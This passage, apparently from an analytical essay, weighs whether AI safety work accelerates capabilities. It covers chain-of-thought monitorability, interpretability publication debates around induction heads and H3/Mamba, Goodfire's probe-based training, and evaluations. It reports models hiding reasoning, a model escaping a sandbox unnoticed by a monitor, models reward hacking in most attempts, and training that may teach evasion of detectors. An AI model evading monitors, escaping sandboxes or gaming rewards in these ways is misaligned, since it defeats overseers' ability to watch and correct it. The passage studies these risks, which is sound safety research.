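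This result bears on an exchange under Christiano's 2023 post. One commenter said Habryka's prediction had been largely falsified, because transformers could barely combine two facts reliably without writing anything down. Another replied that transformers could clearly do complicated reasoning internally and needed visible steps only for the hardest problems. The second commenter now looks much closer to right, and the set of problems that require visible steps is shrinking.

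AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This shows a growing ability to hide reasoning, but AISI gave no figures for how often models do so in normal use.

Another AISI experiment suggests what overseers would lose if they could no longer rely on models' written reasoning. Models tried to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor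 caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Much of the decline seems to come from ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied what makes OpenAI's models better at reasoning without text. One factor was lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts real writing, and better models have lower scores. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Some changes to a model's design had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor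 through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

Reducing perplexity is the basic aim of pretraining, so a developer can erode this safeguard without doing anything unusual. draganover (2026) makes this point in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading companies to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in their own models. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. If the reports are right, OpenAI has adopted the kind of change the 2025 paper warned about. A company that wanted to keep its models' reasoning visible might now have to give up some capability, which reverses the bargain Christiano described in 2023.

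Further training may recover part of what has been lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(chain; output) = H(output) − H(output | chain)

Here *H* stands for uncertainty. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output before seeing the reasoning, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model refuses half of all requests, a reader guessing whether it will refuse starts with one bit of uncertainty, and reasoning that always reveals the decision removes the whole bit. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it doesn't directly teach the model to evade one.

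Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, including one trained to evade a monitor, and all three improved. But these were research models, and a frontier model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything is a harder case. Training might still get such a model to explain its reasoning. The explanation would then depend on the model's tendency to write down its reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues regard as a much less reliable safeguard than its need to do so.

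## Interpretability: whether to publish findings, 2022 to 2025

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, overseers will have to look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability aims to make that possible. But explaining how a network works can also help people build better networks, and by 2023 safety researchers were arguing over whether to publish such explanations. The argument began with a finding about how transformers handle repetition.

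### Induction heads

When a language model has seen "A B" earlier in a text, it predicts "B" when "A" appears again. For example, if a news report introduces a "Mayor Okafor" and uses the word "Mayor" again several paragraphs later, the model can still guess that "Okafor" comes next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. Researchers at Anthropic traced this ability to a component they named the induction head.

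Attention heads are the units in a transformer that draw information from earlier in the text. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. In a text containing "Mayor Okafor", for example, "Okafor" carries a record of "Mayor". When "Mayor" appears again, the induction head finds the token with the matching record, "Okafor", and makes it a more likely prediction. The mechanism does not depend on memorised phrases, so researchers can identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence twice.

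Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads do most of a transformer's in-context learning, which is its use of earlier text to predict later text. This ability lets a user teach a model a task with a few examples in the prompt. They counted looser versions of the heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their case preliminary and indirect.

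A later experiment supports the causal claim in small, ordinary language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes disabling every induction head in three models during an artificial prediction task. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

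Anthropic's researchers gave safety reasons for the work. In-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after it reads a long text, and abilities that appear suddenly in training could include dangerous ones. But the researchers had also identified a small, testable skill that seemed to explain much of the transformer's success, and this finding was useful to anyone designing a replacement.

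### H3 and Hyena

Attention is expensive because each token has to look back at every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. At each step *i*, the model updates its summary *x* with the new token *u* and computes an output *y*:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

*A* controls how the old summary carries over, *B* what the new token adds to it, *C* what the model reads out, and *D* how much of the token passes straight through. The computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. But in 2022 these models were still much worse than transformers at predicting language.

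Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In the "induction head" test, a model reads a sequence containing a special marker that appears again at the end, and must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads letter-number pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then one of the letters, and must give its number. The researchers adopted the claim in Anthropic's paper that skills like these account for most in-context learning. The table gives the accuracy of two-layer models, including two earlier state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces.

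| Design | Accuracy on induction head test | Accuracy on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier designs were bad at storing the token that follows a particular event and at comparing tokens far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both. It turns each token into three signals, *Q*, *K* and *V*, as attention does, and combines them using two state space models:

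output = Q ⊙ SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later "a" again. When the layer reaches "3", the shift model still holds the preceding "a", and the multiplication passes "3" to the diagonal model, which stores it. When "a" returns, multiplying by *Q* releases the stored "3". The layer does roughly what a pair of attention heads does in induction, without comparing every token with every other.

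The improvement carried over to real text. On a collection of web pages, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 (lower is better), compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and one with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

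Two months later, a team with some of the same members removed attention altogether. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used recall and induction tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to decide which properties of attention to copy. They wanted a layer whose calculation depends on its input, that can connect tokens at any distance, and that needs no more parameters for longer texts. Their design, Hyena, alternates multiplications with filters that can span the whole text, and includes H3 as a special case. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less computation in training.

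### From H3 to the hybrid models of 2025 and 2026

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 online post, described the H3 architecture as the first real example its author knew of where interpretability had helped capabilities research. It quoted Hyena's developers, who acknowledged that their work "would not have been possible" without research on understanding transformers, among other things. Still, the post predicted that the H3 and Hyena papers would probably not shorten timelines much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

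*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) built on H3's layer, and Dao had worked on H3. The paper also used induction as a test. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens, while no other design tested succeeded beyond twice the training length.

Mamba's main addition was selection. In H3, *A*, *B* and *C* stay the same whatever the token is, so the running summary cannot easily skip filler or hold on to a name. Gu and Dao made the update depend on the token. In the simplest case it becomes:

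xᵢ = (1 − gᵢ) xᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ uᵢ

Here *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. At 0 the model ignores the token, and at 1 it discards the old summary and starts again.

Gu and Dao measured how much each change contributed in models of about 350 million parameters. H3 had a perplexity of 10.30, which fell to 8.95 when they added selection and to 8.69 in the full Mamba design. Selection therefore accounts for 1.35 of the 1.61-point improvement. They also note that selection generalises the gates of older recurrent networks, which long predate the discovery of induction heads.

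By 2025, the chip company Nvidia was using Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, in models it released for general use. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model with 62 layers, of which 28 are Mamba-2 layers and only 6 use attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a later family that uses a similar mix for efficiency, because a Mamba-2 layer stores a summary of constant size while an attention layer's memory grows with the text.

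Other developers chose a different replacement for attention. *Qwen3.5* notes that Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a design called Gated DeltaNet in most of its layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same general approach by training a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers, designed for close comparison with an existing transformer. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on the MMLU knowledge exam with 49% fewer training tokens, but was slightly worse at code at the end of pretraining. By October 2026, frontier models combined such layers with attention in two standard ways, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026).

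The prediction in the case study was therefore only partly right. H3 and Hyena did not become standard, and hybrids still use some attention layers because a fixed-size summary is bad at exact recall. But several leading open models now use "this type of architecture" if the phrase includes models that replace most of their attention with a running summary. Merrill and colleagues wrote that the field had not agreed on whether the benefits of hybrids justified the cost and risk of switching.

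This progress probably didn't depend much on Anthropic's paper. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the associative recall test, which is closer to what an induction head does than the test they named after induction heads, because it works with any letter instead of one fixed marker. Their results also include an earlier hybrid that combined Gated State Spaces with two attention layers. It reached a perplexity of 19.8, close to H3's 19.6, even though Gated State Spaces had failed the induction test without attention. H3 greatly improved models without attention but only slightly improved hybrids, the kind of model that developers later adopted.

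Gated DeltaNet is even further removed from Anthropic's work. Merrill and colleagues trace it to DeltaNet, a 2021 design, although the newer version adds a forgetting factor much like the one in Mamba-2. Anthropic contributed evidence that recall and induction were worth studying, which made a test on a tiny model a more credible guide to language modelling. That may have saved H3's designers some time, but without it they would still have had the older recall test and a strong commercial reason to replace attention.

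### Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal

Concern about H3 helped prompt a wider discussion of whether interpretability researchers should share their findings. In an April 2023 post, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there was no general answer, and that the decision should depend on how easily a finding could advance alignment compared with capabilities.

They described three ways in which interpretability could speed up AI. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly improve it, although they knew of no case of this happening. A finding might also give someone else an idea. Induction heads had done this for two recent papers, whose authors confirmed to them that the finding was a core motivation. Finally, developers might use interpretability tools to check whether a model had learned a particular concept, and so improve it with fewer rounds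 of trial and error. They also mentioned that exciting findings could add to hype about AI, but considered this much less important.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought existing interpretability work on real networks had caused very few capability gains, but they did not find this very reassuring. It might only mean that interpretability was too far behind the most advanced models to be useful for anything. The better a tool reveals what a model is doing, the more it should help both people looking for deception and people trying to raise a test score.

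They also warned against inferring too much from publications that cause no harm, because a few findings probably have most of the impact. Suppose one finding in 50 would do serious harm if published. A researcher who publishes five findings still has about a 90% chance of seeing no serious harm (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), and those five may be a poor guide to a sixth that is much more fundamental. Their example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by overlapping them. Solving it could help researchers interpret networks much better, but might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten.

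They weighed these risks against the ordinary benefits of publication. Other researchers can find mistakes and build on the work, newcomers can join the field, and small organisations can show funders what they have done. They also thought that capability gains from better understanding might be preferable to gains from larger models and guesswork, although developers could soon modify the resulting designs in ways that made them harder to interpret.

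They proposed sharing riskier findings with smaller audiences. A researcher could circulate a private document among trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, release a public preprint, or submit to a conference. They would restrict foundational insights the most. Methods for detecting a particular concept in a network seemed less risky to them, and another example of a known mechanism carried very little risk. They advised researchers to be cautious by default, because nobody can withdraw an idea once others have read it, but told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

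The induction heads paper shows how hard this policy is to apply. It reported a foundational finding about the most important architecture in AI, so the policy would probably have restricted it to trusted readers at first. Private circulation would have offered the most protection in a case like this, but it would also have done the most harm to safety, because such results draw people into interpretability and give them something to build on.

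Findings shared with one audience can also reach others. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, had spread among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

### Disagreement among researchers

Hobbhahn and Chan printed the views of several colleagues alongside their own. Richard Ngo thought it clearly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He ranked the danger so low among his concerns that he suspected objectors were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities, rather than estimating the consequences.

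Stephen Casper questioned whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much scrutiny when RLHF was already changing the world. He pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, and thought those methods might be especially important to publish. He also argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. A private result can still be misused or copied, and fewer safety researchers can benefit from it.

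Lucius Bushnaq was much more worried. He thought interpretability had not improved capabilities because researchers had "barely figured out the first thing" about what happens inside networks. To detect deception reliably, he argued, they might need to understand language models well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand. He thought that level of understanding would carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because developers had found existing architectures largely by guesswork and had probably left much room for improvement. He wanted researchers to set up trusted channels and confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

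Nanda, a co-author of the induction heads paper, agreed that good interpretability tools would help both safety and capabilities work. But he cared more about which projects researchers chose than about when they published. He wanted a large field that rewarded scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better became its high-status work. Like Casper, he thought researchers should usually avoid projects that would do harm if published. He thought indirect effects, such as attracting people who later work on capabilities, were too hard to track, and that worrying about them was too paralysing.

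In the comments on the post, one reader praised Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, including its work on induction heads, but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful. Another answered that such work could inspire many researchers to produce useful interpretability results. The first reader replied that it had also inspired the Hyena architecture, and suggested recruiting researchers through invitation-only workshops instead.

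### Soares's case for closing some research

A few weeks earlier, Nate Soares had argued for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability and considered it some of the best safety research that many people could work on step by step. He also thought the field was not close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability gains first, so researchers would have to start working in private before then.

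Soares proposed a cross-organisation network of researchers who would share findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that secrecy would slow research, and thought it much more important to keep research aimed directly at capabilities private than to keep interpretability research private.

Soares's plan depends on people recognising in advance when the field is becoming dangerous. H3 appeared less than a year after the induction heads paper, when that paper had already been widely read. A network could close earlier to be safe, but it would give up growth at a time when Soares thought openness was valuable. It would also need to stop members from taking what they had learned into capabilities work. Their promises would be weak protection, because a discovery could be worth billions of dollars.

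One reply to Soares's post argued that he underestimated the cost of secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a series of insights. The commenter thought it would succeed through software that thousands of people used, complained about and improved, as had happened with the standard tools for building neural networks. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. At the first section's invented risk of 0.1 percentage points per month, that trade would be worthwhile only if the tools removed more than 0.6 points of risk.

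Another commenter argued that the danger might grow even if interpretability did not improve. Most advances had come from people altering architectures and seeing what worked, the commenter said, but each trial costs more as models become more expensive, so developers have more reason to look to interpretability for ideas.

A similar dispute followed the H3 case study. One commenter argued that capabilities research will absorb most of any general advance in understanding, because it is easier than alignment and employs more people. The commenter wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values and how to influence them, for example through activation additions, which steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals. Someone replied that the argument does not follow, because one more way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, while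 a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. They added that narrow projects are unlikely to reveal problems that nobody knew to look for.

### A short record and weak tools

In another online exchange, a commenter challenged critics to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that transparency research, another name for interpretability, had decisively influenced. The commenter said the field had made differential progress with "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", and that researchers could confirm this by measuring safety and general capabilities together. One reply named Hyena as a probable counterexample, if the claims in its paper held up.

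Such measurements miss gains in other people's models, which is where an explanation has its effect. A test on the transformers that Anthropic studied would have shown no gain even if H3 had replaced the transformer within a year.

The historical record is more relevant, and in 2023 it mostly supported the commenter. In a comment on the H3 case study, Chan said that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as he knew none of these had contributed to the best models. He therefore thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. But one would expect a record of no gains whether interpretability is harmless or its tools are too weak to help anyone, so the record is consistent with both Hendrycks and Mazeika's ideal of pure safety research and Bushnaq's warning.

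The tools' weakness is not much of a defence of the research either, because weak tools do little for safety. The commenter who favoured research on values complained that interpretability had led to as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities, and that more papers had used it to pursue capabilities than alignment. Others replied that most researchers in the field were trying to understand networks deeply and had never promised quick alignment methods. On that view, both *s* and *t* were close to zero in 2023, and the case for the work rested almost entirely on what it might achieve later.

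By the end of 2025 there was slightly more evidence that interpretability had contributed to capabilities than Chan had described. Nvidia was releasing models made largely of Mamba-2 layers, which descend in part from H3, a design that researchers had built to pass a test named after induction heads. An idea from safety research had therefore reached widely used models. But the induction-heads finding was only one of several influences on H3, Mamba's gains came mostly from its selection mechanism, and Nvidia adopted the layers to save memory and time. The counterfactual speed-up was probably closer to a few weeks on one line of architecture research than to months on AI as a whole.

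This history contains very little evidence about the third route that Hobbhahn and Chan described, in which developers use interpretability tools to improve a model while building it. A company could benefit from those tools without publishing a new architecture or citing anyone. This route became much easier to examine in 2026, when companies such as Goodfire began to promote the use of interpretability in training.

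## Training models with interpretability tools, 2026

Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in early 2026, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of the company's leaders. At about the same time, it announced a new line of research called intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes ordinary training as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards and train again, with little idea of what the model is learning. McGrath wants to use interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from each example, and then choose which of those things it learns.

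### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's illustration is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal signals down into "features", many of which match recognisable concepts. It then estimates how strongly the text affects each feature:

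effect on a feature = average over tokens of *a* × (*g* · *v*)

Here *v* is the feature's direction inside the network and *a* is how active the feature is at a given token. Training uses the gradient *g* to update the model, and *g* · *v* is large when the gradient lines up with the feature. In the pirate example, the affected features included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which nobody had meant to teach. McGrath imagines using a language model to review such a list for every example and choose what to keep according to written principles.

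Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the data still reward talking like a pirate, and the model finds another way to learn it. McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. His main principle is to avoid that fight by changing what training encourages the model to learn. In the interview he gave the example of inoculation prompting, a technique from other researchers in which developers tell a model during training that it may exploit flaws in its tests. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so it does not learn to ignore instructions.

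### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first published demonstration was simpler than the pirate example and dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning has trouble removing them because an expert or a model with web search has to check each claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes for most of this checking. A probe is a small detector that uses a model's internal signals to estimate, for example, the chance that a claim is false.

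The researchers had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the factual claims and labelled the false ones. From these labels the researchers trained one probe to find claims and another to flag likely hallucinations. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes judge whether a retraction or a correction has dealt with the error, and their scores enter the reward:

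reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

During training, these two probes read the internal signals of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text. The model being trained can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own internal signals. It could still find odd text that a probe overrates, as can happen with the reward model in RLHF.

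The complete system, which wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them, cut hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which stopped it from building on early mistakes, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's web summary, adds that inserting corrections gave Gemma without this training 24.9 points of the same kind of benefit. Much of the reduction therefore comes from monitoring a model as it writes, which does not require training against a probe. The monitor also missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught.

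Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. General capabilities hardly changed, with scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moving by one point or less and the tenth, MMLU, falling from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not become more accurate by saying less.

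Prasad and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to evade the reward probes by running them on the trained model's signals. The probes identified good corrections as well as they had on the frozen copy. Gemini's search-based grades, which were not part of the reward, also showed that hallucinations had fallen. The comparison of signals used a single training run, and the researchers accept that more training could change the result. McGrath said in the interview that when they pushed the training further, the model became incoherent before it evaded the probe, so they stopped.

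### Does better control speed up AI?

Critics raise two objections to this work, and either can apply to a method without the other. The capability objection is that better control of training makes better products and so speeds up AI. The evasion objection is that training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade it, which makes the detector less reliable as a safety tool. In the first section's terms, a capability gain raises *t*, and a less reliable detector lowers *s*.

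Goodfire's ambitions are a good argument for the capability objection. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn from far fewer examples and to bring "a dramatically better return to scale". If he is right, the tools will help anyone who trains a model, for any purpose.

The hallucination experiment shows no such gain, and it would pass even Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard. But benchmark scores are a poor measure of what the method might add. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the answer, and probes could provide rewards with little compute where no program can. RLHF extended training to new tasks in a similar way. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) already uses a probe on a frozen model for capabilities work. The probe estimates how useful a practice problem would be for training, and that estimate is used as a reward to train another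 model to invent better problems.

Other attempts to use internal signals as rewards have failed to improve performance. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes features in a robot's control network that seemed to track its progress on a task, but rewarding them did not make the robot succeed more often. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found a probe that recognised correct solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. Evidently, a signal that detects success well does not always work as a reward, so a developer can't count on turning every interpretability finding into a capability gain.

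Tools for finding faults in training data may matter more, because they could spare developers failed training runs. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the institute's openly published training materials to predict how a round of preference training would change a model. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. By then Goodfire was also selling Silico, a product with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan had described such uses of interpretability only as a possibility.

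A developer could settle much of the capability objection by training matched models with and without interpretability tools on the same budget. If the tools let the developer reach a given level of general capability with noticeably less computing or fewer failed runs, the objection is sound, and the saving is a starting point for estimating *t*. If the tools change only the targeted behaviour, the objection largely fails. The models would have to be near the frontier, where a saving could make powerful AI arrive sooner.

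### Does training wear out the detector?

The evasion objection applies to any detector, including a person reading a model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model whenever the detector flags it, the model can stop the bad behaviour or continue it without being flagged. In the second case the developers are worse off than before, because the detector misses the behaviour and they have a reason to trust it. Such training could also undermine a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to use interpretability as a "test set", an independent check on a finished model.

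McGrath agrees that crude versions of the method fail in this way. Besides the frozen copy, he proposes using one group of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. A developer tests a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower methods for testing, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. McGrath concedes that the two groups may rest on the same assumptions about how networks store information, which would limit the test's independence.

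He and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should use these techniques on a frontier model yet. Balsam would not currently use them to make a model less deceptive, and thought there might be some purposes for which nobody should ever use them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered a more general defence while taking no position on Goodfire or on language models. He thinks some ways of connecting a system's internal states to its rewards could be very helpful and others would be terrible, and he wants a theory that distinguishes them. He expects that theory to look quite different from Goodfire's research. His example of a helpful connection is human compassion. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside a learned picture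 of the world. Yet people do not usually learn to escape their compassion as they get older. The example shows that the evasion objection does not always hold, but it does not include a design that developers could use.

Another commenter objected that choosing which parts of a gradient to keep would work only if developers correctly understood every part, because training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they did not understand. Goodfire did not select parts of the gradient in its hallucination experiment, so the experiment is not evidence against this criticism.

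Tests by other groups have had mixed results. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which training against internal signals led to real improvement in some cases and evasion in others, depending on the set-up. FAR AI published a larger comparison a few days after Goodfire's paper. According to McGrath and Balsam, it also found that some set-ups taught models to hide and others did not, and that the quality of the probe mattered a great deal. In November, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reported that some early probe designs stopped working as training went on, while the chosen design held up better.

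Hallucinations are a favourable case because anyone can check a factual claim without looking inside the model. Deception may offer no such check, but researchers can create one with an auditing game, in which they plant a known problem in a model and see whether auditors can find it. McGrath has said he would want reasonably serious tests of this kind before anyone used his methods at the frontier. Researchers could plant the same problem in two groups of models, train only one group against a set of detectors, and give the auditors tools other than those detectors. If the problem survives in the trained group and the auditors miss it more often there, the evasion objection is right about that training method. If the auditors find whatever remains of the problem equally well in both groups, even after much longer training, the objection is wrong about that method.

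Developers can also use a detector without rewarding a model for avoiding it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models exploited flaws in their tasks in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire built probes that detect this and proposed using them to pause a training run, or to find and repair broken or impossible tasks. Training should then push the model much less toward evading the probe. But models trained on better tasks will probably be more capable, so this answer to the evasion objection strengthens the capability objection.

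### What Goodfire publishes and what it sells

Goodfire published its hallucination method in detail but is holding back some of its other work on intentional design. McGrath gave commercial and safety reasons in the interview. His safety concern was that if the last step in a line of research turned out to be dangerous, a company that had published all the earlier steps could not take them back. He said this made him more "cagey" than he found comfortable as a scientist.

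Goodfire's policy resembles the advice to restrict fundamental findings in the 2023 debate over publication. But Goodfire can sell what it withholds, and its customers build or adapt models. Secrecy may therefore keep a technique from the rest of the field while Goodfire's customers use it. It also prevents outside researchers from testing whether the technique makes detectors less reliable.

How much this matters depends partly on how central intentional design is to Goodfire's business. In an online discussion, one critic said the company's "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, citing its marketing and conversations with people who knew the company. Another participant thought this was only one of several directions and said the customer projects Goodfire had made public did not involve it. McGrath confirmed that view. Balsam said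 contracts started at seven figures. He also said much of the work on customers' models still used traditional training methods, but the company wanted to move towards intentional design over time.

McGrath also thought the leading AI companies were unlikely customers, because they would have a strong incentive to copy the technology and bypass Goodfire. But he would not promise never to sell to them. He said Goodfire might offer them monitoring tools, or alignment techniques that brought a "small but bounded" gain in capabilities. The critic expected one of those companies to eventually buy Goodfire.

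In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. That suggests an interest in safety as well as in better training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same month, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Goodfire can do that job only if its detectors still work on the models it examines. Balsam made a similar point in March, saying that a company selling monitoring would destroy part of its own product if its training methods made models impossible to monitor.

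## Evaluations: whether measuring AI speeds it up, 2023 to 2026

An evaluation doesn't change the model, so it can speed up AI only through what people do with the test or its results. Developers can train a model on the test's tasks or similar ones. They can also use the results to find a model's weaknesses and decide what to fix. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to build a good agent around it, and other people can copy that agent. Impressive results can also persuade investors and rivals to spend more.

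How much this matters depends on the skill. A company can't sell a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, so if it uses a test of that ability in training, it will probably do so to remove the knowledge. But companies do sell models' skills in coding and machine-learning research, and they also use those skills to build their next models. Safety researchers test these skills largely because they can be used to improve AI. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, of the non-profit evaluation group METR, said the group's main concern was that AI systems might take over most of the work of improving AI. Progress could then be so fast that a company would not notice its tests and monitoring had stopped working.

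### Christiano's case for publishing results

METR began as ARC Evals, a project Christiano had encouraged. In July 2023 its staff asked him to explain publicly why he thought groups like theirs should share what they learned. He wanted them to publish their tasks, results and frank accounts of what language-model agents did well and badly, even if this revealed small improvements in agent design.

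He was mainly worried that AI would take people by surprise. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a disaster came first. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

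He thought the downside was small partly because published results would mostly inform outsiders, since people who build language models already have a good feel for what they can do. The companies keenest to scale up were also running into shortages of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would have less and less effect. He thought recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, neither of which requires a detailed picture of models' weaknesses. One commenter noted that someone can accept all this while doubting his more controversial view that agents are a safe way to build AI.

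His ratio allows for a large side effect. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and better understanding cuts this to 8%, a benefit of two percentage points. At his ratio, acceleration would add back 0.2 to 0.4 points of risk. At the first section's invented rate of 0.1 points per month, that is two to four months of acceleration, compared with the one to four weeks he had estimated for the release of ChatGPT.

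The benefit is the weaker half of the estimate. Christiano said it was hard to quantify, and it covers everything that might improve people's understanding of AI, so a single test accounts for only a small part of it. It also depends on somebody acting on the results, which an investor can do within days, while a legislature may take years or do nothing.

### What a lost day costs

Christiano applied the overhang argument to extra investment in general as well as to agents. He guessed that half a day is regained for each day lost and that each later day is worth two present days, which again gives a net effect of zero. The table varies the number of days regained per day lost (*c*), across the range he found plausible, and the value of each regained day (*v*).

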